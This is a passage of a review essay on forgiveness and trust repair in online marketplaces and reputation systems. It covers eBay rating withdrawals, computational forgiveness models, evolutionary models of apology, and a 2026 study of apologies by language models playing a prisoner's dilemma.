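Vasalou and her co-authors have a partial answer. The system itself assesses whether the offender is trustworthy, and the underlying model gives a low score to somebody who offends often, severely and on purpose, so in principle the component would show little in a cheat's favour. But the software then has to detect whether an offence was intentional. Researchers can decide in advance that an offence in their experiment is accidental, whereas a marketplace has only what the two parties say and the record of past sales, which will be clean for a patient swindler until the fraud.

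If victims in 2008 regained their trust because the system endorsed the offender, they relied largely on its assessment, though they still made the final choice, as the 2005 design intended. They would then be as vulnerable to the software's mistakes as they had been to the seller's.

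## How later research used and tested the idea

In 2008 and 2009 Vasalou turned from laboratory systems to advice for designers of real websites. Other researchers later built forgiveness into trading software and mathematical models of cooperation. Most of them studied whether a community does better when it gives offenders another chance and whether cheats take advantage of it, leaving aside the victim's feelings.

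### Advice for designers

In *Recovering trust and avoiding escalation*, Vasalou and Riegelsberger (2008) pointed out that research on online trust had concentrated on building and maintaining trust and had overlooked repairing it. They proposed three criteria for repair mechanisms on trading sites and used them to evaluate two existing systems. A year later, with Joinson, they published five provisions for social systems in general. A blog post, *The Application of Forgiveness in a Social System Design* (2010), summarises the five provisions.

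| Provision | What a site could do |
|---|---|
| Respect that forgiveness is between two people | Notify the offender and allow a grace period for a reply |
| Support the reasons for forgiving | Help the victim assess the offender's conduct, intent and apology, and give the offender the means to apologise properly |
| Increase public awareness | Make the offence public so that the community learns from it |
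| Build in flexibility | Let victims take back decisions about trust and accountability |
| Lower attributions of blame | Use the offender's history to stop victims jumping to conclusions about motives |

The grace period would probably help accidental offenders most. A seller who sent the wrong product could replace it before a bad rating did any damage. Publicizing offences could harm these same members, because public exposure is a punishment, and Vasalou and Pitt had worried that honest members would leave if the community punished them for accidents. A site could publish only the offences that remain unresolved after the grace period, but then members would never see anyone make amends successfully, which is presumably the best example to learn from.

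The 2009 paper also has stricter conditions for forgiveness. According to the blog post, forgiveness comes after the offender has acknowledged responsibility and made amends, and even then it isn't automatic. In the 2005 scenario, Lidia gives Nick another chance without waiting for him to make amends.

The blogger objects that a banned troll can open another account, and doubts that many communities would moderate themselves this way. The blogger thinks the provisions best fit buying and selling sites. eBay had already tried something close to the fourth provision.

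### Withdrawing ratings on eBay

From 2004 to 2008, an eBay buyer and seller could agree to withdraw their ratings of each other. This was meant to encourage people to put a bad transaction right. But Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, quote advice from 2007 that a seller who receives a negative rating should post one in return before asking for a withdrawal, to gain leverage.

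Some sellers seem to have retaliated against negative ratings to pressure buyers into withdrawing them. Bolton and his co-authors examined 573,567 eBay transactions from June 2007. Sellers who had answered a negative rating with one of their own started the withdrawal process in 39% of cases, compared with 16% for sellers who had left no rating. But the retaliators' requests succeeded less often. Buyers who already felt cheated may have refused to give in, even if that meant keeping a negative rating themselves. Or sellers who retaliate may be worse at dealing with people.

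Bolton and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 248 participants and 60 rounds to separate the effects of the rules from those of the kind of people who use them. The buyer chose whether to pay, and the seller chose the quality of the goods. Afterwards they could rate each other and then improve on their choices. In some sessions they could also agree to turn negative ratings into positive ones.

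| Both sides rate each other | No withdrawal | Withdrawal allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who pay at first | 80% | 57% |
| Average quality at first | 43% | 33% |
| Paying buyers who get a positive rating at first | 93% | 76% |

The chance to repair a bad deal later made traders behave worse at first, and honest traders received more negative ratings. Traders later made up part of the shortfall in quality, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. The clearer lasting harm was that ratings became a poorer guide to how a trader had behaved. In markets where only buyers gave ratings, allowing ratings to be withdrawn had no significant effect on quality.

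Many of these withdrawals would not count as forgiveness under Vasalou and Pitt's definition, because a buyer who withdraws a rating to get rid of a retaliatory one may be as resentful as before. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against forgiveness itself, but it shows what can happen when a site lets the offender put pressure on the victim.

eBay dropped mutual withdrawal in 2008 and moved to a system in which, in effect, only buyers rate sellers. Soon afterwards it let sellers ask buyers to revise a rating, up to five times for every 1,000 ratings received. The seller is supposed to find out what went wrong, apologise and resolve the problem before sending the request. This is close to the sequence that restored trust in Vasalou's experiments, where an apology worked only once the offender had acted on it. The limit also does some of the work of the "frequency of past offences"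 in the 2005 model, because a seller can repair an occasional lapse but not a habit, and nobody at eBay has to work out what the seller intended.

### Forgiveness calculated by software

Software agents that trade or share information for their owners need a rule for dealing with agents that let them down. Marsh and Briggs (2009), in *Examining trust, forgiveness and regret as computational constructs*, set out to formalise regret and forgiveness alongside trust so that artificial agents could use them. In their account, people can feel regret when someone they trusted betrays them, and both parties can feel it when a deal that should have gone ahead doesn't. Vasalou and Pitt's model doesn't cover the second case because it starts with an offence. A reputation system may also never record the mistake of refusing to deal with an honest seller, because no transaction takes place.

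Radu Burete and colleagues (2010, 2011) used a much simpler rule, in which forgiveness grows with time. An agent's reputation recovers after further successful transactions or after a long enough quiet period. The rule needs no information about intent or apologies, but it treats a swindler the same as a careless packer, so a swindler can regain their reputation by waiting.

Binmad and Li (2017), in *Improving the Efficiency of an Online Marketplace by Incorporating Forgiveness Mechanism*, criticised most forgiveness models, including Vasalou's, for using only what had happened between the two parties. Their design adds the views of other members. The criticism applies to much of the 2005 model but less to the later work, since Vasalou's experimental systems displayed ratings from other members, and the offender's history in the community is a reason to forgive in the 2009 paper.

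In Binmad and Li's marketplace, a central program called the "Forgiveness Facilitator" calculates whether to forgive a seller. It acts when an offender asks for forgiveness, or when a buyer wants to find a usable seller among those with bad reputations. It considers five factors:

- **Intent**, estimated from the seller's record of successful and failed transactions.
- **History**, meaning successful minus failed transactions with this buyer, divided by their total.
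- **Apology**, based on how honest and how prompt it is.
- **Severity**, based on what the buyer lost.
- **Importance**, meaning how much the buyer depends on what the seller offers.

Four of these factors come from the work of Vasalou, Pitt and Piolle. Importance differs from the others because it predicts renewed business better than it predicts goodwill. For example, a buyer may go back to the only seller of a spare part while still resenting them.

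The program calculates a value from each of three points of view:

| Point of view | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | History + apology + importance − intent − severity | 0.5 |
| Other buyers | Sum of each member's (history − severity), + apology + importance | 0.3 |
| Other sellers | Apology + importance − sum of each member's severity | 0.2 |

It then puts each value F through a curve that levels off at 1:

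adjusted value = (arctan(F − α) + arctan α) ÷ (π/2 + arctan α)

A larger α makes the curve rise more slowly. Binmad and Li set α to 0.5 for the victim and 5 for the two communities. The program takes the weighted sum of the adjusted values as the overall score and forgives the seller if that score exceeds 0.5.

These formulas work badly for the one-off sale that interested Vasalou. Intent is 1 minus the product of two success rates, the seller's rate with everybody and the seller's rate with this buyer, with a discount for sellers who have made few sales. When an established seller fails a first-time buyer, the success rate with that buyer is zero, so intent takes its maximum value of 1, however good the seller's record is elsewhere. History is −1. Even with a perfect apology, the greatest possible importance and no severity, the victim's value is −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, and the adjusted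 value is also 0. The two communities can add at most about 0.31, so the score can't reach 0.5, which means that an honest seller who makes one mistake with a new customer can't be forgiven.

Binmad and Li's simulation couldn't have exposed this, because it drew the value of each factor at random between 0 and 1. They used NetLogo, an agent-simulation program, to simulate a marketplace that began with 50 sellers and 100 buyers. In each of 2,000 periods, they chose up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 sellers at random and marked them as defective, which lowered their reputations. In the ordinary marketplace, buyers avoided any seller whose reputation had fallen below zero and paid a cost to look for another, giving up after three attempts. In the forgiving marketplace, buyers dealt with such a seller if the forgiveness score was high enough, with a limit of two acts of forgiveness.

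With up to 20 defective sellers per period, the forgiving marketplace completed as many as 50% of possible transactions, compared with 22% in the ordinary one. It also had about half as many untrusted sellers, and its buyers spent less on switching.

The gain is large, but the simulation's design nearly guaranteed it. The simulation chose defective sellers at random, so a seller with a bad reputation was no more likely to fail next time than one with a good reputation. Avoiding sellers with bad reputations only wasted buyers' time and lost sales, and almost any rule for giving sellers another chance would have helped, even a random one. The simulation shows that a market does worse if it permanently excludes people for bad luck. It doesn't test whether the five factors can identify the people who deserve forgiveness, because it included no habitual cheats.

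### When an apology is too cheap

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) presents an evolutionary model in which cheats are central. Its players face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player either cooperates, which means losing 1 point and giving the other player 2, or defects, which changes neither score. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each can save a point by defecting. Games last ten rounds on average. The 100 players in the population tend to copy the strategies that earn the most points, so those strategies spread.

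Before the first round, a player can give up a small part of their payoff to propose that both cooperate in every round. If either then defects, the agreement ends and the defector must give the other player 4 points as compensation. Players can also defect by mistake. At an error rate of 0.1, both act as they intended in 81% of rounds, so most agreements between honest players break before the game is over.

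When players could not apologize, the most successful ones proposed agreements, kept them, and defected for the rest of the game once an agreement was broken. Martinez-Vaquero and his co-authors call this strategy revenge. It led to more cooperation than having no agreements, but a single mistake could ruin a good partnership.

They then allowed a player who defected to apologise by paying the other player, which kept the agreement in force. Whether this helped depended on the size of the payment. The payoffs per round below show why, using the model's figures but leaving out mistakes and the cost of proposing an agreement.

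| Payment with each apology | Cheat who always defects and apologises | Honest partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two honest players earn 1 point each per round. A cheat saves 1 point by not cooperating, so cheating is more profitable than honesty when apologising loses the player less than 1 point. In that case, players who repeatedly defected and apologised took over the population, and there was less cooperation than with revenge alone. When apologising lost them more than 1 point, honest players who apologised for their mistakes did best. When the loss was very high, around 7 points in one of the main versions, honest players lost too much by apologising for mistakes, and revenge did best again.

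The model also suggests how large a reparative action has to be, which Vasalou and Pitt had left open. To keep cheats out, the payment has to exceed what the offender gained by defecting, but it can be less than what the victim lost. Here the offender saves 1 point while the victim loses 2, so a payment of 1.5 discourages cheating without fully compensating the victim. But a marketplace might find the offender's gain hard to estimate, particularly in a fraud.

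The apology in Martinez-Vaquero and his co-authors' model is closer to what Vasalou calls a reparative action, because it gives the victim something of value. Their result supports her finding that words alone are not enough, but for a different reason. The simulated players have no doubts for an apology to overcome, and apologies that give the victim little fail because cheats exploit them.

Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2016) compare their model with Vasalou's in *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness*. They say their model includes some of the reasons to forgive in her 2008 paper, namely the apology and efforts at repair, and perhaps part of the offender's past record. It leaves out intent, severity and earlier kindness. They also consider apology and forgiveness less relevant to one-off encounters, because their players have no reputation to restore. eBay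 sellers do have reputations, and they suggest that a site could demand more compensation from offenders with poor ones, so that a seller with a long clean record would pay little for a mistake.

Experiments with people partly support the emphasis on cost. Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009) found that people consider a costly apology more sincere. But Fischbacher and Utikal found that apologies can backfire after deliberate offences, which shows that intent still matters. They think apologies work by helping to reveal what the offender meant, so an apology has nothing favourable to reveal when the victim already knows the harm was deliberate.

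*When It's Good to Feel Bad*, a paper on the evolution of guilt, concludes that apologies can work if they require a sacrifice, are impossible to fake, or have some combination of the two. A real blush is hard to fake, but a blush displayed by software, as in DigitalBlush, is easy to fake if members can trigger it at will, and it then lets them apologize with little sacrifice.

Words alone can still influence onlookers. In two studies of eBay users, replying to a negative rating with an apology repaired trust better than replying with a denial, because people found the apology more believable. These users judged sellers from written comments, so they were more like prospective customers than victims.

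### Apologies between AI agents

Han, who helped create the evolutionary model, has since studied apologies by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) had four commercial language models play a prisoner's dilemma, each against a copy of itself. The researchers told both players how the previous round had supposedly gone. Each player then decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

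The models differed a great deal. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after defecting and rarely after cooperating. Mistral Large 3 often apologised when it was the victim. In the 30 trials of this kind without any earlier history, both players apologised and then both defected. After defecting while the other player cooperated, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% of the time if it hadn't.

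When repair failed with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, it was more often because the victim didn't cooperate. After defecting against a cooperative partner and apologising, GPT-5.5 cooperated 96% of the time, but the partner did so only 66% of the time. For Gemini the figures were 99% and 46%. Many of these offenders were ready to cooperate, but the victim wouldn't take the risk. Vasalou designed the forgiveness component for this situation.

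In a second experiment, an apologising model could also take over some of the other player's penalty points. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 and Gemini did this after a one-sided defection, but not when Claude and Mistral did. The models chose whether to apologise and take over points, so taking over points may not have caused the cooperation. Ufeoshi and colleagues could test this by assigning apologies and point transfers at random, and by adding a condition in which the victim sees reasons to forgive.
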